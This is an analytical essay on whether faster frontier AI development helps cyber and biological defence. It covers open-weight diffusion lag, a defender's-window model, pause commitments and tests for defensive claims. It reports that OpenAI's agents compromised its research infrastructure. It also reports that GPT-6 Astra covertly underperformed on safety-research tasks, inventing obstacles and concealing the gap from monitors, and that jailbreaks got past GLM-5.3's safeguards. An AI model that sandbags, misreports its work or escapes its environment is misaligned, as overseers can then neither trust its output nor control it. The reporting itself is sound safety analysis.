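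The comparison with gain-of-function research is unfair to AI in one respect, because a general model has many uses besides preparedness, while an enhanced flu virus has almost none. It is too generous in another, because AI companies pay for their own training. The American government could pause gain-of-function work because it funded most of it, but a funding pause would hardly affect AI companies. The pause does show that a government can stop one dangerous line of research while the rest of a field continues. OpenAI has accepted a similar limit in its own programme, where approved biodefence uses of its models exclude planning or carrying out the research described in the 2025 order.

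### Speed, specialised tools and access

The strongest argument for faster general development is that a much better model might invent a medicine that today's models might never find, perhaps a single drug that works against a whole family of viruses. A stockpile of it would protect people from the first day of an outbreak. Someone who thinks an attack is likely within a few years, whatever the leading companies do, has a real reason to want that model soon.

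A drug invented by an AI model would still need years of trials and manufacturing, and a model able to invent it could probably also help design a worse threat than the one the drug treats. If such models became widely available about a year after they first appeared, attackers would be able to design that threat before patients had the drug. Cybersecurity defenders can at least use a head start of some months to install patches, but in biology the same head start might cover only a drug's design and first tests in people.

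The case for more funding and faster development is stronger for specialised tools than for general models. RFdiffusion, which designs proteins, still compares well with a much larger general model in laboratory tests, and software that checks DNA orders or sorts sewage data is of little use to an attacker. Not every specialised tool is safe, though, since a program that designs proteins can also design toxins.

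Restricted access suits biology better than cybersecurity. Almost every organisation has software to protect, but few laboratories develop vaccines, and air filtration protects people whether or not they use an AI model. A developer can therefore withhold detailed help with viruses from nearly all its users without leaving most people less protected, as long as it quickly approves legitimate researchers, including those in poorer countries.

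Restrictions on a model will work only until an open-weight model has the same skills. After that, the attacker's remaining difficulties are physical. Someone with instructions for making a virus still has to get the DNA, so the companies that sell it will need to be checking orders by then.

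## How long a lead lasts and what it is spent on

A developer can restrict a capability to careful users only until an open-weight model has it too, and a country can use a lead for safety work only while the lead lasts. The defensive argument therefore depends heavily on the diffusion lag, the time open-weight models take to match closed models, which outsiders can use only through their developers. Researchers measure the lag by finding the first closed model that scored as well as a given open-weight model on a set of tests and calculating the time between the two.

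### Estimates of the lag

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates how far open-weight models lag in hacking. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) estimates their lag in general ability, which Epoch AI also averaged over the early months of 2026. Two government bodies tested GLM-5.2, the Chinese model that Hugging Face used to investigate its break-in. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and its American counterpart, CAISI, published its results in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

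| Source (2026) | Open-weight model | What the tests measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, summer | GLM-5.2 | Separate hacking skills | 4 months |
| AISI, summer | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months |
| Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May | Best at the time | General ability | 4 months on average |
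| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 93 days |

CAISI measures the lag as the time between the release of GLM-5.2 and the release of the closed models it matched. Anthropic's June forecast of 6 to 12 months for models like Mythos Preview also counted other developers' closed models.

Estimates of the lag differ partly because they stop counting on different dates. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. The model had not changed, but the lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. The lag at release matters most to defenders, because attackers can download the model that day. Raschka starts counting only when a closed model goes on public sale, so a security team with early access may have had more time than the measured lag.

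Developers also choose what to train. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reports that Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, had GLM-5.3 practise finding software flaws. The model scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, and beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which was only about two months old. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot, by contrast, deliberately weakened its model's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights. An open-weight model can thus be close to the frontier in general ability but further behind in hacking, or the reverse.

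Public tests probably make the followers look better than they are, since developers can train for them. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, concludes that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. If so, Raschka's three months could be nearer six. But private tests can overstate the gap, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside companies, and faults in how those companies run them can lower the scores.

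The size of the gap also depends on how much computing the tester pays for. The Decoder describes a Lyptus Research study in which one OpenAI model handled hacking tasks that would take a person 3.1 hours. With a token budget five times as large, it handled tasks of 10.5 hours. The study put open models about 5.7 months behind on hacking. It also found that the length of tasks the best models can handle had been doubling every 5.7 months, so an open model would manage tasks roughly half as long as the best closed one.

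Anthropic soon concluded that its forecast had been too long. On 29 September, less than four months after the forecast, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for the company in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time but failed against Claude. Anthropic sells Claude, so it has an interest in that comparison, but AISI also notes that anyone with a model's weights can often remove its training to refuse harmful requests.

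Barry's estimate is less alarming because a gap of six to seven months puts GLM-5.3, released in August, level with models from January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. Anthropic described one skill, building a complete exploit without help, whereas Barry combined many tests. Anthropic's description is probably the safer guide for planning repairs, since an attacker needs only the skills to break in.

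Open-weight models are also cheaper to run. In AISI's simulated attack on a company network, a full run cost about $85 with two of Anthropic's models and an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2. A second lag is the time a capability takes to reach ordinary computers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the frontier within a year.

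### How a lead leaks

A developer loses much of its lead through publication. Engineers also take what they know to new employers, and customers can study the product. In its April action plan, OpenAI summed this up as "techniques spread, competitors adapt, research gaps narrow".

Rivals also learn from seeing that something works. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and kept its method and full reasoning secret. The Chinese company DeepSeek matched it 130 days later with an open-weight model, R1. DeepSeek knew from o1-preview that the approach was worth the money. It then published its own method, which made the approach easier for everybody to copy, including American companies.

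Followers can also train directly on a leading model's answers, which is called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which is hard to distinguish from a busy programmer's use. Anthropic also said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

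People disagree about how much of the Chinese laboratories' progress comes from distillation. 佘 (2026) points out in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that Moonshot released the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro after American companies had tightened their defences against copying. Moonshot attributes the earlier jump in Kimi K3 to its own work on the model's architecture. The timing suggests that Moonshot may not have needed distillation for the newer model, but any answers it had collected earlier would still have been useful. Distillation is also limited because copying another model's answers doesn't teach a laboratory how to build a better model.

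Stealing a model's weights removes the lag at once, because the thief then has the model. In 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began giving them to approved researchers. Stolen methods can also help a rival. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres for the benefit of China.

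### A simple model of the defender's window

To see when speeding up helps defenders, let *L* be the diffusion lag and *R* the remediation time, both counted in months from the day defenders first use the new capability. Defenders finish their repairs with *L* − *R* months to spare.

Now suppose that the developer speeds up and has the capability *S* months sooner. Some of the speed leaks to rivals, so let *f* be the share of it that they also gain. Attackers then get the capability *f* × *S* months sooner than they would have done. The time left in the defender's window after the repairs is

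*W* = *L* + (1 − *f*) × *S* − *R*

The table uses a lag of 6.5 months, the middle of Barry's range. The other numbers are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Case | *S* | *f* | *R* | Months to spare (*W*) | Attackers get the capability sooner by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | – | 5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Speed-up, most of it leaks | 3 | 0.8 | 5 | 2.1 | 2.4 months |
| Speed-up, none of it leaks | 3 | 0 | 5 | 4.5 | 0 |
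| Speed-up, all of it leaks | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1.5 | 3 months |
| Speed-up makes rivals hurry | 3 | 1.5 | 5 | 0 | 4.5 months |
| Faster repairs, no speed-up | 0 | – | 2 | 4.5 | 0 |

If 80 per cent of the three-month speed-up leaks, defenders gain 0.6 months and attackers get the capability 2.4 months earlier. Cutting the repair time by three months gives defenders as much extra time as a three-month speed-up with no leakage. To gain those three months by speed alone, with 80 per cent leaking, the developer would have to speed up by 15 months, and attackers would get the capability a year sooner.

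A low *f* favours racing. That assumption would be realistic if rivals worked from their own ideas, had few chips and could not copy or steal the leader's work. It is unrealistic if they catch up mainly by following, because a follower starts sooner whenever the leader does. The share can exceed 1 if a rival responds to the leader's speed by investing more than it otherwise would, as in the security dilemma.

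There is some evidence that *f* has been high. Epoch AI put the general lag at around three months in October 2025, and Raschka's figure from more than a year later is about the same. In hacking, AISI found a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, but only 4 to 7 months for those it tested in the summer of 2026. The frontier advanced rapidly in between, so a faster frontier has not so far left the followers further behind. This doesn't prove that the leaders' speed caused the followers' speed, since Chinese companies may have improved for other reasons.

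Supporters of chip controls can answer that policy can change *f*. Better security, less copying of models' answers and fewer smuggled chips would lower it, and the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for would raise *L*. But the same measures would lengthen the window even without a speed-up. With a 12-month lag and the original five-month repair time, defenders would have seven months to spare if developers kept to their present pace.

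The formula treats *R* as fixed, but a better model could raise or lower it. Some work, such as replacing old equipment, doesn't need the new model at all, so defenders have less time for it if attackers get the capability sooner. Volunteers who maintain open-source software would need years to clear the reports they already have, so their *R* is too large for any plausible speed-up to give them time to spare.

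Publishing a fix for a flaw can also help attackers. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 study fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to Firefox users. The model worked out the flaws from the fixes, combined them with other flaws and built a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 each once the researchers had built their test system. The fastest attempt took 12 hours.

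Here the attacker didn't need a frontier model, because the defenders had already found the flaw. Mozilla and Google now update their browsers every week, and Ament and colleagues think even that may be too slow. They suggest keeping each fix private until it is ready to install, which would shorten the dangerous part of *R* without a new model. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed, although the researchers spent about $100,000 on them.

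### OpenAI's slowdown

The months a developer gains help safety only if it spends them on safety, as OpenAI did with some of its time in the summer of 2026. On 20 July, after finding that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down the service that runs its training tasks in separate compartments and brought it back with restrictions, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. For two weeks it also stopped training its newest models intended for release with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds.

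On 7 August, early tests suggested that Astra, a model in development, might be able to find and exploit serious flaws in well-defended systems on its own. OpenAI calls this level "Critical". Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, even if the company does not plan to release it. OpenAI moved the work into isolated test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthened the encryption of its weights.

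OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, said the company's largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold because OpenAI wanted more evidence from smaller runs that its safeguards worked and its models behaved as intended.

In the week after 7 August, the share of OpenAI's graphics chips that went to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent, while other classes of model received 17.2 per cent more. If Astra-class models had been using about 22.5 per cent of the chips beforehand, the two changes would have cancelled out. OpenAI gave up some progress on its strongest model but put much of the freed capacity to other uses.

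Monitoring takes up resources for longer. OpenAI now monitors everything Astra does, and all training and testing in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. This takes about 20 per cent of the computing power used to run the monitored models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The share of the company's total computing power is smaller, because only some of its computing is monitored.

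The restrictions on Astra did not delay its release for long. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated Critical for cybersecurity, a few days before 8 September. This was about a month after the first evidence of danger. Lehane wrote the next day that Astra had needed to pass a mandatory alignment evaluation before wider use inside the company. By 23 October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described how the company would resume frontier training with stronger defences. Meanwhile, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Google released Gemini 4 Argon in October.

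This is evidence that a developer will accept a delay for safety. The two-week pause was about 15 per cent as long as the lag Raschka measured in December, so it was a noticeable loss of time. But OpenAI slowed down because its models had broken out and a test had given a worrying result, and it would have had reason to do so even without a lead. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the delay was long enough. OpenAI's managers can reject the recommendations of its internal safety group, and a committee of its board oversees their decisions.

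OpenAI had a much larger lead when it finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. It spent more than six months testing and adjusting the model before releasing it in March 2023, which is probably the best example of a developer using a lead to be careful. That July, OpenAI promised its team researching how to control superintelligence a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received close to that amount. OpenAI disbanded the team the same month.

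### Promises to pause

In April 2026, Anthropic used its lead to keep Mythos Preview off general sale. Two months earlier, it had dropped its promise to pause training more powerful models whenever its safety measures could not keep up. It had made that promise in 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The third version replaced it with regular reports on risk and a public list of safety goals, and separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

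Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. TIME reported when the policy came out that Anthropic still expected to delay development if it believed it was leading the race and judged the risk of catastrophe to be significant.

The condition fits the defensive argument well, since it treats a lead as what allows a company to be cautious. It also makes the promise easy to escape. America may be months ahead of China while its best companies are only weeks apart. OpenAI, for instance, matched Mythos Preview's hacking skills within the same month. Each company can therefore reasonably doubt that it is the leader, and might never slow down if it waits for a clear lead.

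A related exception in OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to say so publicly if it does this, and to remain more protective than that developer. Open-weight models such as GLM-5.3 could make the exception easier to invoke. Both policies give the leading companies a reason to want shared rules, which both now ask for.

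The followers have also shown some restraint. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security companies tested the model, then released them under a licence that lets anyone use and change it. Moonshot weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, which may help for longer, although anyone with a model's weights can retrain it. Each week a follower waits gives defenders another week without requiring the leader to go faster.

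### When the model does the safety work

Developers increasingly expect AI to do much of the safety research that a lead is supposed to allow time for. Lehane describes using each generation of AI to make the next one safer. If this works, developers could do a lot of safety research in a few months, and a company would have a good reason to build a better model first.

OpenAI found a problem with this plan in November. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* describes a test its staff ran after seeing GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during some safety research. They gave the model matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as capabilities research, meaning work to make models more capable. Astra completed about 10 per cent of the graded items on the tasks labelled safety research and about 16 per cent on those labelled capabilities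 research. It did not tell anyone that it was doing worse on the safety tasks, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the difference.

The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts. Some of the tasks involved, for example, teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI says an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them, so the result may not apply to ordinary safety work. But the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap, and Astra's gap grew during reinforcement learning, for reasons OpenAI has not identified.

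If the same gap held for all the safety research a company gave to such a model, three months of the model's work would produce what two months should have, and the company might believe it had made full use of all three.

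## How to tell defensive investment from general acceleration

Developers rarely say that they are racing, and most of what they build has some defensive use, so the word "defensive" in an announcement settles very little. An outsider can learn more by putting six questions to the project behind it:

1. Would the defensive work go ahead if the next frontier model arrived late?
2. Does the defence improve on its own, or only as general capability rises?
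3. Does the tool help the owner of a system more than an outsider?
4. Who gets the tool, in what order, and do they have to trust the developer?
5. Does the defensive reason ever lead the developer to slow down?
6. How much does the developer spend on defence compared with frontier training?

The questions work better for single decisions, such as funding a programme or starting a training run, than for whole companies. OpenAI could honestly give good answers about its help for water utilities and bad ones about a training run it began the same week.

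### If the next model came late

A defensive project that would go ahead even if the next model were delayed is not a reason to build that model faster. To apply this delay test, a developer can list the project's steps, mark those that need a model that doesn't exist yet, and work out what share of the time and money those steps take.

For much of the work in Glasswing and Daybreak, that share is small. After attacks on American water systems in 2026, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free use of its models and technical help. Their staff used models that already existed to review code and settings, confirm which weaknesses were real, and write and check repairs while the water kept running.

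OpenAI's slowdown in the summer of 2026 came close to testing whether a company can expand defensive work without speeding up its frontier models. On 3 September, OpenAI announced a billion dollars for Daybreak, its defensive programme, about two weeks after saying that its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold. Holding back that run didn't stop OpenAI from expanding the programme, but the test was imperfect because the company began releasing GPT-6 Astra at about the same time.

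The answer also depends on whether other developers delay. If only one company delays, its customers may face attackers who use a rival's stronger model, and the same defensive work will protect them less well. Sales of new models probably pay for subsidised access, as a developer might argue, but by that reasoning every profitable product would count as a defence programme.

### What improves without a better model

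If a defence improves only when models become more capable, a developer can report defensive progress without having done any defensive work. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) developed a way to check for the same problem in safety research, by examining whether tests that researchers present as measures of safety mostly measure how capable a model is.

They began with 26 chat models and 12 ordinary capability benchmarks, on subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled the models' scores on each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Then they used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most. This first principal component accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation. A model's capability score is the sum of its rescaled results, each multiplied by the weight of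 its benchmark.

Finally, they used Spearman's rank correlation to compare the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A value of 100 per cent means the two rankings are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and −100 per cent means one is the reverse of the other. A higher safety score always meant a safer model.

| What the safety benchmark measures | Correlation with capability |
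|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday morality (ETHICS) | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81% |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 79% |
| Avoiding discrimination in simulated decisions (Discrim-Eval) | 33% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −31% |
| Not repeating the user's opinion back (Sycophancy) | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for cyberattacks (WMDP) | −86% |

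For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the two main American college entrance tests, which are meant to measure the same thing, correlate at about 82 per cent. Ren and colleagues treated any correlation under 40 per cent as low. They concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked general capability, and that intuition was a poor guide to which ones did.

The method works for defence too. Suppose a laboratory has five models and two capability benchmarks, coding and maths. When two benchmarks rise together, the first principal component gives them equal weights of about 0.71. Model A scores 1.41 standard deviations below the average in coding and 1.5 below it in maths, so its capability score is 0.71 × (−1.41 − 1.5), or about −2.1. To assess defence, the laboratory measures the share of planted flaws that each model finds in a program and the share of misuse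 attempts that the model's safeguards block.

| Model | Coding | Maths | Capability score | Flaws found | Misuse blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 20 | −2.1 | 20% | 70% |
| B | 40 | 50 | −0.5 | 35% | 40% |
| C | 50 | 40 | −0.4 | 30% | 90% |
| D | 60 | 60 | 0.9 | 60% | 60% |
| E | 70 | 80 | 2.1 | 75% | 80% |

With no ties, Spearman's correlation is 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. For flaws found, only B and C swap places, so Σ*d*² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 90 per cent. For misuse blocked, Σ*d*² is 14 and the correlation is 30 per cent. A company that replaces model D with model E can announce better flaw-finding even if no one worked on defence. Blocking misuse evidently depends on something else, presumably the work put into safeguards.

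Ren and colleagues argue that researchers should concentrate on problems that will remain as models grow, since bigger models will solve the others anyway. The same reasoning applies to defence. Flaw-finding will probably improve without subsidy, so extra money for defence would do more good if spent on repairs and replacing old equipment.

However, a correlation cannot show whether a measure is any good, since one that varied at random would appear independent of general capability. It cannot show the effect on attackers either. The −86 per cent in the first table means that the more capable models knew more that would help in a cyberattack, so the progress that raised some safety scores also increased a danger. Five models are far too few for a real study, and the 26 in the original sample, which include Llama 3 and Mixtral, are much weaker than today's.

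In a 2026 paper, Chan and colleagues suggest that developers compare how well AI does on safety research and on capabilities research, and ask staff on safety teams and other teams how much time it saves them. They warn that AI may speed up safety research less than capabilities research because safety results are harder to measure. OpenAI made a comparison of this kind and found that GPT-6 Astra completed fewer items when staff described a task as safety research.

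### Owners and outsiders

A tool is defensive in Buterin's sense if it helps defenders more than attackers, even when both have it. Researchers could test this by giving the same tool to two teams. One would defend a system with the owner's advantages, such as access to private code and the right to install fixes, and the other would attack from outside. The researchers would then compare how much each team improved over its performance with the previous tool.

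Whether a new tool favours defence can depend on which comparison the assessor chooses. Suppose the owners close 20 flaws and the outsiders exploit 10 with the old tool, and the figures rise to 60 and 40 with the new one. The owners have gained 40 and the outsiders 30, but the owners' total has tripled while the outsiders' has quadrupled. The owners' larger gain may also not make up for the extra attacks, since one exploited flaw may be enough to ruin a hospital.

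The answer can also change from one program to the next. Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anyone who could connect to a machine running OpenBSD could crash it. Because OpenBSD's code is public, an attacker with the same model could have found the flaw as easily as the maintainers. The maintainers benefited because Anthropic told them first. Owners of closed software have a larger advantage and depend less on an AI developer's goodwill.

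### Who gets it first

When a tool helps both attackers and defenders, the order in which they get access matters most. The useful facts are when the first partners, a typical small organisation and the likely attackers each got the capability, how many applicants the developer refused, and whether those applicants could appeal.

By this measure, Glasswing did very well for some defenders. Many partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks when Anthropic announced the project in April, and at the end of September Anthropic concluded that open-weight models of that kind had arrived. The first partners therefore had a head start of about half a year. A security team that first gained access under the programme Anthropic opened on 6 October had no head start with that level of skill, but it may have had one with the newer Mythos 5.1, since every tier includes Anthropic's most capable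 models. Approved users also face less of the filtering that blocks risky requests.

Unlike users of an air filter or a computer-checked proof, users of these programmes have to trust the developer to choose fairly, protect the model from theft and not withdraw access at a bad moment. This trust matters more as AI does more of the research because, as Chan and colleagues point out, a few people could end up controlling AI development with little outside supervision. Outside inspectors would help, as would the independent body Anthropic has suggested for large security projects.

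Wider access is not always better. Giving a virus-design model to thousands of vetted users would improve fairness but reduce safety, so this test works best for comparing programmes of the same kind.

### Whether defence ever means waiting

A developer that says it must hurry when rivals are close, and must extend its lead when they are far behind, will hurry in either case, so its conduct can't be explained by what it says about defence. Before a training run, a better developer could write down which findings would delay the run, for how long, and who would check. Outsiders could then compare what it did with what it promised, as they can with OpenAI's pause in July and its restrictions on Astra in August.

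Amodei now accepts that defence can be a reason to slow down. In January he still called a substantial slowdown untenable, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) he argued that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough, and that developers had to improve capabilities more slowly so that prevention could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he added principles for legislation. One of them is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI keeps improving itself, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

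The November essay still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", although Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. In practice the company seems unwilling to slow down alone. It filed a share prospectus in October, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, understood to mean that pacing has to apply across the industry. He also took recursive self-improvement to be the core of the business plan, because the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Lawyers write prospectuses to warn investors about everything that could go wrong, so the filing is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do in an emergency, but it is hard to reconcile with a speed limit that doesn't also bind rivals.

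Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. That is far longer than America's lead over China, so it probably requires an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to it. He still treats a lead over China as necessary, but his plan would easily pass the restraint test because he would use every extra month of lead to delay.

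Slowing down may also shrink the leader's lead less than it seems. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, point out that if American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have weaker models to copy and less advanced methods to steal. The model of the defender's window gives a rough estimate of the effect. If followers gain 80 per cent of any speed-up, they may also share 80 per cent of a slowdown. In that case, a three-month delay by the leader would delay attackers by 2.4 months and shrink the lead by only 0.6 months. Defenders who don't need the new model would gain 2.4 months for repairs.

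A developer can pass this test by choosing triggers for slowing down that will never go off. Slowing down is also not always the right decision, because if attackers already have a capability, holding back a model that could stop them protects nobody. A credible answer includes both the circumstances that would justify a delay and those that would not.

### What the money shows

A billion dollars is small compared with what a frontier AI developer spends on computing power. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). No comparable figure for OpenAI in 2026 is public. Its total costs in 2025 were $34 billion, or an average of $17 billion per half-year, and close to half went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing power, according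 to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relied on press reports of OpenAI's accounts.

| Announced for defence in 2026 | Form | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, up to $100 million | Usage credits | $8.945 billion, its compute and infrastructure for six months | 1.1% |
| Anthropic, $4 million | Cash donations | The same | 0.04% |
| OpenAI, $1 billion over six months | Subsidised access, with training and support | $17 billion, all its costs for six months at the 2025 rate | 5.9% |

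OpenAI's share is larger partly because the cost figures are old. If its costs have doubled since 2025, the billion dollars is about 3 per cent of them. OpenAI has not said how much of the billion is cash. It lists another $17 million for open-source security, which also mixes credits with direct support.

Credits should also be counted at what they cost the company, which is less than their price. If running the model cost 40 cents per dollar of credit (an invented figure), Anthropic's $100 million in credits would cost it $40 million. The $4 million in cash would need no adjustment.

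These comparisons use total spending, which includes the cost of answering customers' requests. The test should use spending on training frontier models, which neither company has published. If a third of Anthropic's computing bill went on training, the credits would equal about 3.4 per cent of the training bill. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies report how they divide their computing power, to governments in confidence if necessary.

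Defence looks smaller still next to Anthropic's future spending. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. That covers many years, so it would be unfair to compare it with a single programme, and comparing growth over time is more useful. Anthropic's quarterly operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion between the second and third quarters of 2026, so a defence budget that didn't also rise by about two-thirds would have become a smaller share of the total.

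The spending test can expose exaggerated claims about priorities, but it is little help in judging whether the money works, because a small budget can still fund good defence. A free warning to the right maintainer may prevent more harm than a million dollars of credits that nobody has time to use. It is also debatable how much of developers' spending on their own security and alignment research to count.

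### Five cases

The table applies the tests to two access programmes, two policy proposals and a software project in which Claude wrote machine-checked proofs for 123 open-source libraries.

| Test | Glasswing | Daybreak | Verified software | 12 to 24 month lead | Buterin's hardware pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Chip controls go ahead, but the lead may shrink | Delay is the purpose |
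| Independence | Repairs yes, finding flaws no | Repairs yes, finding flaws no | Proofs last, but better models prove more | No, a lead is a gap in general capability | Yes, it needs chips and a treaty |
| Ownership | Mainly through early access | Mainly through early access | Yes | Depends on who leads | Stops everyone |
| Access | Partners chosen by Anthropic | Applicants vetted by OpenAI | Anyone can check a proof | Democracies first | Same rule for all, but any one signer can stop everyone |
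| Restraint | Kept the model off general sale | No commitment in the programme | None | In principle, with no number of months | Yes |
| Spending | About 1% of compute, in credits | At most about 6% of costs | – | – | – |

The last row covers only the programmes in the spending comparison. The rows shouldn't be added up, because they don't deserve equal weight in every case. The hardware pause does well partly because it isn't a product, but it could do a lot of harm if used badly. Barnett and Scher support building a similar "off switch" before anyone decides whether to use it, and argue that the ability to monitor and restrict AI would also reduce risks such as terrorism and international instability.

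Some entries could reasonably be different. The verified-software project could be rated lower for independence, because better general models made it quick when earlier verification projects had taken years. It could also be rated higher, because its proofs would keep their value even if model progress stopped.

Whether pursuing a lead counts as defensive depends a lot on the policies that come with it. Anthropic asked mainly for chip controls and measures against copying, which would work without a new model. A government that adopted only the target of a 12-to-24-month lead, and pursued it by training faster, would do worse on nearly every row.

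### If general capability is the best defence

Someone who favours building the next model quickly can object that these tests are circular, because general capability may be the best defensive investment. Mythos Preview found a bug in FFmpeg, which a great deal of software uses to handle video, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The proofs for open-source libraries also came from a general model. On this view, the independence test counts generality against the investments that have worked best.

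The objection is right if the independence test is used alone. A high correlation with capability shows that a defence depends on better models, but not whether that is a good reason to build them sooner. The delay and restraint tests help to answer that question without assuming that general capability is bad for defence.

A supporter of the next model can answer the delay test by naming a defensive task that today's models cannot do. Pachocki's example of stopping rogue agents is a good answer, because that work would have to wait if the next model came late. Clearing the backlog of old software flaws is a poor answer, because today's models can already work on it.

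The restraint test starts from the supporters' own argument that capability is valuable because defenders use it. If so, it loses much of that value when defenders can't keep up with what they already have. Open-source maintainers, for instance, have repaired only about an eighth of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them. Someone whose concern is defence should have a repair rate in mind below which they would prefer to wait, and a developer who cannot name one is relying on some other reason for speed.

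The delay test will miss some benefits, perhaps including the largest, because nobody can list in advance everything a stronger model will make possible. Anthropic could hardly have named that particular FFmpeg flaw in a plan. But the same model will also help attackers in ways nobody foresaw, and a developer who counts only the unforeseen benefits to defenders has not made a case for defence.

### Reserving AI labour for defence

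Even a developer that fails some of these tests could commit a share of its *AI labour* (the research and engineering that its models do inside the company) to defence. Suppose its models do the work of 10,000 researchers and it reserves a fifth, or 2,000, for defence. If the next model lets the same chips do the work of 30,000, defence gets 6,000 without a new decision, whereas a fixed sum of credits wouldn't grow.

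Outsiders would need to verify the share of computing power that a developer uses for defence. Chan and colleagues expect automation to shift computing power towards running models inside the company, and suggest tracking how it is divided among research activities. But companies would first have to build systems to classify their use of it, and the labels would be easy to abuse. Ren and colleagues observe that research by a safety team often counts as safety research by default. A developer could similarly relabel ordinary coding as defence, so hospitals, software maintainers and public-health agencies should have a say in choosing the defensive tasks.

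Planning for defensive work could begin before AI systems are able to do it. One of Barnett and Scher's open questions is which research a national AI project should have ready for AI systems to do once they can automate safety work. A similar list for defence might include rewriting old programs in safer languages, testing repairs and proving the security of widely used libraries.

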